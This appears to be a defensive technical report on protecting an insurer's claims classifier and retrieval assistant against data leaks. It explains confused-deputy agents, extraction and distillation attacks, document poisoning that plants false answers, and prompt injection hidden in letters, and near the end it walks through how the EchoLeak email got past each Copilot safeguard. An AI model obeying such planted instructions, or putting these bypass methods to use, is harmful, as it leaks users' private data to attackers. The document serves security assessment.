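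Nobody will read all the logs, so ENISA asks organisations to define detection rules as well. A few rules based on the role table would catch much of the misuse. One could flag the training job if it reads claims on a day without a training run, when it has no reason to. Another could flag a broker who normally scores ten drafts a day and suddenly scores 500, and someone should then call him. Every few months, the owner of each part should also compare the rights people hold with the rights they used, and remove the unused ones.

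### How many organisations lack these controls

Security vendors and journalists most often quote figures from IBM's annual study of data breaches, which first covered access controls for AI in its 2025 edition. Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* (2025) reports that 13% of the organisations studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had. According to IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), 97% of those with such a breach lacked proper AI access controls. In the 2026 edition, about one in five organisations reported an AI-related breach, and 92% of these lacked the controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

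Every organisation in the sample had some kind of data breach, so the 13% does not apply to companies in general. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the study, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports 3,558 interviews across 16 countries and regions, and notes that IBM sells the identity and security products that the findings support. The 97% is also based on only about 78 cases, which is 13% of the 600 organisations in the 2025 study.

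A high percentage of victims without access controls proves little by itself, because other organisations might lack them just as often. The 2026 edition allows a rough check. In it, IBM says 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. If that means 40% of all 602, about 241 had controls and 361 did not. One in five of the 602, or about 120, had an AI-related breach, and 8% of those, or about 10, had proper controls. The rate of AI-related breaches would then be about 4% among organisations with controls and 31% among those without.

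The difference is large, but it probably exaggerates the effect of access controls. IBM's wording differs between the two figures, and a manager whose AI system has just suffered a breach is likely to judge its controls harshly. Companies with good access controls also tend to do other things well. The study supports giving access rights a high priority, but it is not a basis for estimating how many breaches better controls would prevent.

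IBM also found that fewer than half of the organisations were actively securing "non-human identities", the accounts that belong to programs. Agents add more of these accounts, and an agent's access rights are harder to set correctly than those of a training job that does the same thing every month.

### Agents and the confused deputy

If the insurer goes ahead with its plan to let the assistant send mail, and also lets it update claims, the assistant becomes an agent. The agent should have its own account, and each log entry should also name the employee for whom it acted. Running it under a developer's account would be the quickest setup, but the logs would then show the developer changing 200 claims a day, and nobody could tell which changes were his. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives similar advice, including narrow permissions that the system enforces while the agent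 runs.

An agent with its own account can still give users data they are not allowed to see. The agent serves motor clerks, injury specialists and managers, so its developers may give it access to everything that any of them needs. Anna, a motor clerk, is not allowed to open injury claims. If she asks the agent about a neighbour's back injury, the claims database receives the request from the agent's account, which has permission, and returns the file. The agent then tells Anna what it contains.

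Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them. The problem is much older than language models. In the classic example, a compiler, a program that translates code, has permission to write to a company's billing file because it records usage there. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save his output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

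Agents are especially prone to this because they take requests in ordinary language, and some of the text they read comes from strangers. The database should decide whether to grant access by checking the account's permissions, whatever the model has written. A line in the system prompt telling the agent not to discuss injury claims with motor clerks may work most of the time, but users can rephrase the question, and no test can cover every phrasing.

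To decide correctly, the database needs to know who is asking. The agent should be able to do only what both it and its user may do:

$$R_{\text{effective}} = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{user}}$$

Here $R$ stands for a set of rights, and $\cap$ for the rights that two sets share. The table applies this rule to Anna and the head of claims.

| Right | Agent | Anna | Agent acting for Anna | Head of claims | Agent acting for the head of claims |
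|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read motor claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read injury claims | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail to customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve payments | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The database has to check both the user's rights and the agent's. If it checked only the agent's, Anna could read injury claims. If it checked only the user's, the agent could approve payments whenever the head of claims was using it, and a hostile letter in his files might trigger a payment. The login service can issue a token that names both the user and the agent and expires after ten minutes. The search index has to apply the same rule to documents. A task that runs at night without a user needs its own role with narrow rights.

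Limiting the agent to permissions that Anna also has keeps her from using it to see data she isn't allowed to see, but it doesn't protect the insurer against instructions hidden in a repair shop's letter. Suppose Anna asks for a summary of a motor claim, and the letter in the file contains an instruction to mail the claimant's details to an outside address. Anna and the agent are both allowed to read the claim and send mail, so the database and the mail server would let the agent follow the instruction.

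The insurer can narrow the rights further by task:

$$R_{\text{effective}} = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{user}} \cap R_{\text{task}}$$

To write a summary, the agent needs read access to one claim and no access to mail. Ordinary software has to set the task before the agent reads the letter, for instance when Anna presses a button marked "Summarise". If the model chose its own access rights after reading the letter, the letter's author could influence the choice.

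### What approval steps add and cost

Some tasks need both outside text and the power to act. To answer the repair shop's letter, the agent must read it and then send mail. The insurer can let the agent draft the message and set the mail server to send it only after Anna approves it. She may well notice if a reply to a garage in Leeds is going to an unfamiliar address with a medical report attached.

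If the agent sends 300 messages a day and staff take 30 seconds to check each one before approving it, they spend two and a half hours a day on approvals. They will also get worse at it, because someone who has approved 299 harmless messages is unlikely to read the last one closely. It makes more sense to require approval only where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, such as a change of bank details or a message to an address that is not on the claim. If that leaves 15 requests a day, staff can spend a full minute on each and finish in 15 minutes.

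The approval screen should show the recipient, text and attachments directly from the message waiting to be sent. A summary by the model is not enough, because a letter that can mislead the model about what to send can also mislead it about how to describe the message. The mail server must then send exactly what Anna saw. She should be able to approve only actions she could take herself, and a large payment should need a second person's approval, as it would without an agent.

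Approval also doesn't prevent leaks that occur before anyone presses a button. A hostile letter could still cause data to leak through an image address while Anna was reading the draft, so the insurer has to block outside images in the chat window.

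## What outsiders can learn from a model's answers

Brokers use the insurer's portal to see scores for their drafts, so the insurer can't stop them from querying the classifier without closing the portal. Each score depends on the classifier's parameters, which depend on the claims in the training data. A broker can therefore learn something about both without stealing a password. How much he learns depends on what the classifier retained from training and how much of that the scores reveal.

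### Why models retain individual records

Training lowers a model's average error on the insurance claims in its training data, either through general rules or by fitting its parameters to particular claims. General rules are enough for most rear-end collisions. But if one claim comes from a beekeeper whose van overturned with forty hives inside, no general rule covers it, and training can lower the error on that claim only by memorising it. The claims a model is most likely to memorise are therefore often the ones that can be traced to a particular person.

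Duplicates make this worse, because a record that appears ten times accounts for ten of the $n$ terms in the average error and so has ten times the influence on the parameters. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that language models reproduce memorised text much less often after training on data without duplicates. Removing duplicates takes little work, but the insurer should look for near-copies too. A handler who corrects a typing error and saves the claim again creates a second record that an exact comparison will not match to the first.

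Data scientists watch for overfitting, which means that a model does much better on its training data than on new data. If a claims classifier gets 2% of training claims wrong and 9% of test claims, an outsider has a good chance of telling the two groups apart. Stopping the training earlier or using a smaller model narrows the gap. But the gap is an average, and a classifier with 3% errors on both sets could still have memorised fifty unusual claims out of 200,000, so a small gap is poor evidence that an outsider can't tell whether a particular claim was in the training data.

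### Finding a record, extracting one and copying the model

The three main oracle attacks differ in what the attacker must already have.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What he gets |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The record, or most of it, and the model's answer to it | A guess at whether the record was in the training data |
| Training-data extraction | A model that generates text or images, many attempts, and often the start of a record | Contents of records he did not have |
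| Model extraction | Many inputs and the model's answers to them | A working imitation, or some of the parameters |

A dishonest broker might attempt membership inference by entering the details of a neighbour's accident and comparing the score with the one he would expect from a classifier that had never seen the claim. He can estimate the expected score by training a few small models on similar claims. A clear difference would suggest, though not prove, that the claim was in the training data and that the neighbour had therefore filed an injury claim.

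Training-data extraction mainly concerns language models, because they can output enough text to reproduce passages from their training data, while a fraud detector outputs only a score. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. The model had memorized this text, although it did not normally output it.

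Newer models have more safeguards, but extraction still works on some of them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and Koyejo (2026) tried to extract books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They measured success by how much of a book came back in long matching blocks, and concluded that extraction remains a risk despite model and system safeguards. They told the companies and waited 90 days before publishing. A book is easier to extract than a private letter if the training data contain many copies and quotations of it, so the result is weak evidence of how often models would leak a text that occurs only once.

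Model extraction can recover actual parameters. Carlini and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, using the ordinary paid interface. A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of $d$ numbers, $g(x)$, by a large table of parameters $W$ to give a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary:

$$z(x) = W\,g(x)$$

The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, while the model's internal width $d$ is only a few thousand. The lists of scores $z(x)$ can vary in only $d$ independent directions, however many questions someone asks. Anyone who collects enough full lists can count those directions to find $d$ and can work out $W$ up to a change of coordinates, but the rest of the model stays hidden. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after learning of the attack.

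In distillation, developers train one model on another's answers. Companies commonly do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing it to its model Claude without permission. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million. Anthropic also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

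These are one company's claims about its competitors. In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the accusations. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. An assessor can take the method seriously without settling who is right, because it requires only accounts and patience.

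### Differential privacy and its bound

Removing duplicates and reducing overfitting make leaks less likely, but neither sets a limit on them. Differential privacy does. Let $M$ be a training procedure that makes some random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that $D$ contains one extra record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

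$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. A small $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means that the procedure would have produced nearly the same models, with nearly the same probabilities, without the record. The term $\delta$ (delta) allows for a small probability of failure. It has to be far below $1/n$, because a procedure that simply published one of the $n$ records at random would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$.

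The bound on membership inference follows in two steps. Any test an attacker uses, however clever, answers "member" for some models and "not a member" for the others. Call the first set $S$. If the record was in the training data, the test answers "member" with probability $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$, which is its true-positive rate. If the record was not there, it answers "member" with probability $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$, its false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

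$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Suppose $\delta$ is negligible and the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. With $\varepsilon = 2$, $e^2$ is about 7.39, so he can detect at most 7.4% of the members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^8$ is about 2,981, so the bound is 2,981%, which is no limit. Swapping the datasets and applying the definition to the answer "not a member" lowers the bound only to 99.97%.

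| Epsilon | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful cap | No useful cap |

Even 7.4% can hurt the people concerned. If half of the people a broker suspects are in the training data, up to 88% of his "member" answers could be right. If only one in a hundred is, at most about 7% could be. But the bound describes the best possible attack, and known attacks usually do much worse. A model with an epsilon of 8 may resist every attack tried on it, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that.

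The differential privacy guarantee also covers only one record at a time. In the worst case, someone with five claims in the data has five times the epsilon, so an epsilon of 2 becomes 10. Duplicate records weaken the guarantee in the same way. The insurer should therefore define a "record" as everything about one claimant. The insurer also retrains its model every month, so a claim that stays in the data for a year influences twelve models. Adding up their epsilons of 2 gives 24. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but a supplier who quotes the epsilon of a single training run leaves out the other eleven.

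### Private training and what it costs

Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how training adjusts the parameters. Ordinary training takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that record. It then moves the parameters in the average direction. Private training adds two operations:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

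Here $g_i$ is the gradient for record $i$, $\eta$ the step size and $B$ the batch size. The first operation, clipping, shortens every gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$. If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 20 from the beekeeper's claim would shrink to 1, while a gradient of length 0.5 from a common collision would stay the same. No record can then change the sum by more than $C$. The second operation adds random noise $z$ so that an observer can't tell whether any particular record contributed. Engineers use $\sigma$ to set the size of the noise in proportion to $C$. They then calculate the total epsilon from the noise, the batch size and the number of steps.

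The noise stays the same size however many records are in the batch, but a pattern's signal grows with the number of records that share it, so the classifier learns common patterns and loses rare ones. This is a problem for the insurer because fraud is rare and new kinds of fraud are rarer still. The insurer should train the classifier with and without privacy and compare the two versions on each kind of fraud, because overall accuracy could barely change even if the private classifier misses most staged accidents.

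Language models have the same difficulty with facts that few documents mention. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes this problem as a trade-off between privacy and hallucination, the models' tendency to state false things.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as its ordinary Gemma 2 models. Google reported an epsilon of 2 and test results roughly level with those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest privately trained model with openly available parameters, but it is small for a language model, so a company that wants a capable assistant is unlikely to find one with this privacy guarantee.

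Many developers instead take an ordinary language model and apply differential privacy only when they train it further on their own data. This protects their data but leaves the original training data at risk, so *VaultGemma* warns that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security. Differential privacy also does little against model extraction, because it preserves the general patterns an attacker needs to copy the model.

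### Showing less and limiting queries

ENISA recommends reducing the information in a model's answers, for example by giving users the predicted class without its probability. The insurer's portal could show brokers "more evidence needed" instead of a score of 0.63. This change is easy to make. It hides the small score differences that the simplest membership tests rely on, and makes each answer less useful for copying the classifier. Honest brokers would lose some guidance. ENISA also suggests varying the detail by user, so investigators could still see the exact score.

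Reducing the model's output does not stop a determined broker. Suppose the message changes at some claim amount between £0 and £10,000. He tries £5,000, then keeps trying the middle of whichever half contains the change, and after ten drafts he knows the amount to within about £10. Membership inference can work in a similar way, because a model often keeps its answer through larger changes to a record it has memorised than to other records. ENISA acknowledges in a footnote that more queries may get around reduced output, but its table of controls has no entry for limiting queries, the obvious control to add.

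Limiting each account's use works only if accounts are hard to get. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report average about 670 per account, a number that a busy customer could plausibly reach. The insurer is better placed than Anthropic because its brokers are registered firms with contracts. It can limit drafts per firm and per claim, so that ten employees can't each test a different version of the same accident.

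Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and companies hide these steps because they are valuable training material for rivals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that, starting in July 2026, attackers tried to recover this hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption or entering a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains one method. OpenAI sent the reasoning to customers as an encrypted block, which their software returned with the next request. The attackers gave a block from one conversation to a model in another and asked the model to decrypt it.

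OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users in two days, and said the requests did not necessarily succeed. That is about four per user, too few for any sensible per-account limit to catch. OpenAI has since stopped users from replaying another user's block and added checks that withhold answers that might expose reasoning.

Both companies report large improvements since then. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attacks in an internal test succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that copiers harvest. OpenAI's result depends on how good its own automated attackers are. Anthropic's estimate can include only the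 harvesting it detects, so it would also show a fall if copiers got better at hiding. Neither company can see the trade in conversation logs from legitimate accounts, which Tom's Hardware describes as hard to stop.

### How much secrecy helps

ENISA also advises organisations to publish less about their models and training data. Without the model's parameters, an attacker has to send queries, which take time and leave logs. An attacker who doesn't know where the training data came from will find it harder to build the comparison models for a membership test. A company that publishes its parameters can't take them back when someone discovers a new attack.

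But attackers can often manage without these details. ENISA itself concedes that in many cases research has shown that "minimal information is sufficient to mount attacks". Ahmed and colleagues had no access to the parameters of the four models they tested. Secrets also spread through former employees and suppliers, and a company that relies on secrecy may not notice when they get out.

Secrecy also keeps out people who would report a flaw. Tom's Hardware describes independent researchers who found they could recover a strong model's encrypted reasoning as plain text by giving it to a weaker model from the same company. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported the problem. After the companies acknowledged it, the researchers could no longer carry out the attacks. They had the same access as ordinary customers, and researchers with more information might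 have found the flaw sooner.

It makes sense to keep parameters and training records secret and to judge the other controls as if the attacker knows everything else. Differential privacy passes that test because its bound holds even against someone who knows the training procedure, the values of $C$ and $\sigma$, and every other record, as long as the random noise stays secret. Hidden scores and query limits don't pass, so they are better as additions than as the main protection for injury claims. The insurer loses little by telling an auditor its epsilon and its test results.

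### What federated learning protects

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each computes an update to the model's parameters from its own records and sends only the update to a central server. Three insurers, for example, could train a joint fraud classifier without sharing their claims with one another. ENISA recommends federated learning to reduce the risk of data breaches, and it does avoid creating a central store of everyone's data that attackers could target.

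The updates can still reveal records, however. Take a simple model that computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ from a claim $x$, and suppose one insurer bases its update on a single claim. The gradients are

$$\nabla_w \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}$$

Suppose several insurers train a shared model, and one sends the server an update computed from a single claim. Anyone who sees the gradients for the weights and bias of a neuron in a fully connected first layer can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover the claim exactly, unless the bias gradient is zero. An update computed from a thousand claims is much harder to undo because it mixes them together, but an unusual claim may still stand out. The insurers can use encryption that lets the server see only the sum of their updates, and add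 noise as in differentially private training.

Federated learning also doesn't prevent the finished model from leaking its training data. If the joint classifier memorised the beekeeper's claim, brokers can still find it through the portal. An assessor should therefore accept federated learning as an answer to "who holds the data?" but still ask for a membership test.

### Testing for leaks

The most direct test uses planted marker records. The data team invents 1,000 claims with unusual details, since unusual claims are the most at risk, and adds a random 500 of them to the training data. After training, the team runs a membership test on all 1,000. Because the 500 were chosen at random, any difference in how the classifier treats the two groups comes from training on those 500. The markers need a hidden tag so that nobody counts them as real claims or pays them.

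The team should report the detection rate at a low false-positive rate, because average accuracy can hide serious leaks. For example, an attack on 2,000 records, half of them members, might identify 20 members with certainty and guess the rest by tossing a coin. It would expose 20 people, yet its average accuracy would be 50.5%, close to chance.

With 500 markers left out of training, a false-positive rate of 1% means five false alarms. Suppose the team sets the threshold at that rate and detects 60 of the 500 planted markers, or 12%. That exceeds the 7.4% cap for an epsilon of 2, which is evidence against a supplier's claim of that epsilon. It isn't proof, because five false alarms in 500 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, for which the cap would be 17%. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with any confidence, the team would need around 10,000 markers outside the training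 data.

The test is worth running twice, once with only what the portal shows and once with exact scores from the model file. The first run shows what a broker could learn today, and the second shows what he could learn if somebody copied the file. The second result still holds if the portal's design changes.

For a language model, a marker can be an invented sentence that ends in a random six-digit number. After training, the team checks whether the model rates the planted number as more likely than the other 999,999 possibilities. Planting some sentences once and others ten times also shows how much repetition affects memorization. The insurer can do this only where it controls the training. It can't plant markers in the original training data of the supplier's model, so it has to ask the supplier for test results. The documents that the assistant fetches at question time need separate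 checks.

Developers who can't plant markers can use real training records if they have a sound comparison group. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on the first 100 tokens (words or word fragments) of 10,000 emails from their training data. For comparison, it used emails from a separate collection. Many of these contained news articles that had probably reached the training data by another route, so the researchers removed those emails and kept 2,000 others. Leaving them in would have put memorised text in the comparison group and made the models look safer than they were.

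The test ends with a review of the query logs. Anthropic found synchronised timing, shared payment methods and repetitive prompts focused on a few abilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI also list new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and usage out of proportion to the subscription. The insurer can look for groups of drafts that differ in a single detail, and for brokers who score many more drafts than they file claims, such as 400 drafts and three claims. It should group accounts by firm, payment details and network address before counting, because someone copying the model will spread the queries across accounts. The logs contain details of real accidents, so they need the same protection as the claims.

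The agencies also advise AI companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. That would be a mistake for the insurer, because if it suspected the wrong broker, a false score might harm an honest claimant and nobody outside would know why. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its safety system below 0.1%, but a rate of 0.1% would still flag a thousand of every million innocent accounts. The insurer has few enough brokers that it can instead suspend the scores and phone the firm.

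A colleague can test the review by playing the dishonest broker for five working days, with 25 drafts a day from each of twenty test accounts, or 2,500 drafts in total. The reviewers should find these drafts without knowing which accounts to look at.

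## What the system retrieves and gives to the model

Planted markers reveal little about what the insurer's assistant could leak, because most of that information is in the folders the system searches, not in the model.

### From a folder to an answer

A program prepares the documents in advance. It splits each one into short passages, because a forty-page manual covers too many topics to match any one question well. A model called an encoder then turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system stores the passage and its embedding together in an index.

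When Anna, the motor clerk, asks a question $Q$, the system computes an embedding for the question too and compares it with every passage $T_i$:

$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages, which may be the same model, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how close two lists of numbers are. The system takes the $k$ highest-scoring passages, often five, and combines them with the system prompt and Anna's question into one text, the prompt. The language model receives the prompt and writes an answer.

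Unless the developers add other checks, the search compares only meanings. It doesn't check who is asking, who wrote a passage or whether anyone has tampered with it.

| Step | Permission | Origin | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The passage loses the file's access list | It loses the sender's name | A rule and its exception land in different passages |
| Storing | The index keeps last night's access list | Letters and manuals share one index | The index keeps the old text after someone corrects the file |
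| Searching | Files the user may not open rank like any others | A stranger's letter can outrank the manual | Text written to match the question rises to the top |
| Assembling the prompt | Forbidden text reaches the model | Outside text sits next to the developers' instructions | One planted passage colours how the model reads the rest |
| Answering | The answer repeats forbidden text | The user can't see where a statement came from | The model garbles a correct passage |

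The splitting program should therefore attach four labels to every passage: the file's identifier, its access list, its source (such as "employee" or "repair shop") and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text). Software can check these labels at every later step, but it can't easily reconstruct them if they are lost.

The assistant can then fail in three ways. It may show Anna material she is not allowed to read, give her a false answer that somebody planted in a document, or follow an instruction in a document and send data out or change a record. Perfect permission checks would prevent only the first, because Anna is allowed to open the repair shop's letters.

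### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the index holds 10,000 documents, each short enough to form a single passage, and Anna may read 400 of them, or 4%. A system that filters late searches all 10,000, takes the five best matches and then removes those she may not read. If her 400 documents are no more and no less likely to match than the others, she can expect to keep 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 documents. The chance that she keeps none is about

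$$(1 - 0.04)^5 \approx 0.82$$

So the assistant finds nothing for about four questions in five, even when one of her 400 documents contains the answer. Fetching more documents improves this only gradually.

| Documents fetched | Expected number Anna may read | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 50 | 2 | 13% |
| 125 | 5 | 0.6% |

Even with 125, she would get fewer than five about 44% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least five, the system would have to fetch about 230. In practice, Anna mostly asks about motor claims, which she is allowed to read, so late filtering will often do better than this for her. It will do worse when a question is about a subject where most files are restricted.

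A system that filters early compares the question only with Anna's 400 documents and returns the best five. With an index this small, that takes a fraction of a second. Very large indexes link similar embeddings so that the system can follow the links instead of comparing the question with every embedding, but the search can stop too soon if most documents along the path are forbidden. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes several remedies, such as adding more links or giving each role its own index. Separate indexes require storing a document once for every role that shares it. Late filtering can take less computation when someone is allowed to read most of the index. If the head of claims is allowed to read 9,500 of the 10,000 documents, fetching six leaves him at least five about 97% of the time.

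Whichever filter is used has to run before the text reaches the model, because an instruction in the system prompt cannot replace a permission check.

The filter is safest in the database itself, because the database applies its rule to every query, including those from a new feature whose developer forgot about permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, reports that moving the check into the database engine cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. This is weaker evidence, because if both rates come from 1,000 queries, the difference is two leaks, and zero in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

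### Permissions that have gone out of date

Developers can also filter passages by their labels, keep a separate index for each group of users, or put a gateway in front of the database. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) points out that all of these need authorisation information at the time of the search, and that information may be out of date.

The insurer's index copies files every night. Suppose it also copies their access lists. At nine on Monday morning, the head of claims notices that all staff can open a file about a colleague's suspected fraud, and he restricts it. The folder enforces the change immediately, but the index keeps the old list until its next copy at two in the morning. For 17 hours, the assistant will quote the file to anyone who asks a related question. If the nightly job copies only files whose text has changed, the leak could last for months, because restricting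 a file doesn't change its text.

Late filtering doesn't help if it uses the same outdated list. The insurer should use the copied list to narrow the search to Anna's 400 documents, then check in the live document system that she may still open each of the five documents the search selects. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar second check just before the text enters the prompt. Five extra checks per question add little work. A document that Anna gained access to this morning will still be missing until tomorrow, which is inconvenient but doesn't leak anything.

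Saved answers and old conversations need the same treatment because they may contain text from a file that Anna has lost the right to read. No check helps if the folder's own permissions are wrong. A salary list may have sat in an open folder for years without harm because nobody knew where to look, but the assistant will find it in seconds. The insurer should review its widely shared folders before it indexes them.

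An assessor can test for stale permissions quickly. She creates a file containing an invented word, waits until the assistant can find it, then removes a colleague's access to the file and immediately has him ask the assistant about the word.

### Planted documents that give false answers

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can add a few texts to a database but cannot read the database or query the language model. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer. For the attack to work, the search must select his text, and the model must give the wrong answer after reading it. The researchers made the text resemble the question so that the search would select it, and had a language model write a short, plausible passage supporting the wrong answer.

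Researchers planted five texts for each of 100 target questions in a database of 2,681,468 texts, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The planted texts made up about 96% of the passages the system retrieved for those questions, so the model received almost nothing else. In a version of Wikipedia nearly eight times as large, with 21,015,324 passages, the attack succeeded for 94 to 100% of the questions, depending on the question set.

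Adding documents to an index may not dilute planted texts the way adding examples to a training set dilutes false labels, because the search picks out whatever resembles the question. Genuine text on the same question does help defend against planted texts. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages instead of five, at most a tenth of them could be planted, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one question set. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which larger collections weakened the attacks.

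*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. The insurer could still be vulnerable. The answer to "What is the limit for repairs without an inspection?" probably appears in one paragraph of one manual, so two letters that state a higher limit would outnumber it.

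Routine quality tests are unlikely to reveal planted texts. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, only 0.3% retrieved a planted text, and none of the answers changed.

Newer attacks use a single document. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), the models often rejected plain commands to ignore the other passages. Attacks worked better when the document acknowledged the correct answer and then presented the false one as an updated record. These documents succeeded 50 to 75% of the time against a defence that relies on the model's reasoning. Reviewers should therefore be suspicious of unexpected corrections as well as strange commands.

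These rates don't transfer directly to the insurer's assistant. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight language models and found that success depended strongly on the model. *Confundo* (2026) notes that researchers often test with very short documents, which the system never has to split, and that slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effect. It then presents an attack that works despite splitting and rephrasing, so splitting documents is not a reliable defence.

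One defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. If four genuine passages give a limit of £1,000 and a planted one gives £5,000, the planted figure is outvoted. But if only one of the genuine passages mentions the limit, the vote is tied. The method also needs five answers from the model, one for each passage, instead of a single answer.

Defences can introduce errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions under four conditions, using clean and poisoned databases with and without each defence. Some defences prevented attacks but also led the model to give the attacker's answer where it had not done so without the defence. The defences also ranked differently depending on how they were scored. An assessor who sees only the share of attacks that a product stopped should ask for the results from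 the other three conditions.

### Instructions in a document: EchoLeak

A planted instruction can do more harm than a planted fact, because the model receives the developers' text and a stranger's text in the same prompt and has no reliable way to distinguish them.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its users' data. Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker needed no account and the victim did not have to click anything. The email covered many everyday office topics, so an ordinary question to Copilot was likely to retrieve it. It also contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive information in the prompt into an image address,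 so that the victim's browser would send that information to the attacker, as could happen in the insurer's chat window.

Microsoft had safeguards against this, and the researchers got past each of them.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for instructions to the model | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Removal of outside links from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing links |
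| A list of approved sites for images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
| References to the sources of an answer | The email told the model not to mention it |

Permission filtering worked, since Copilot fetched only what the employee was allowed to read. The attacker's text exploited her permissions, as in any confused deputy attack.

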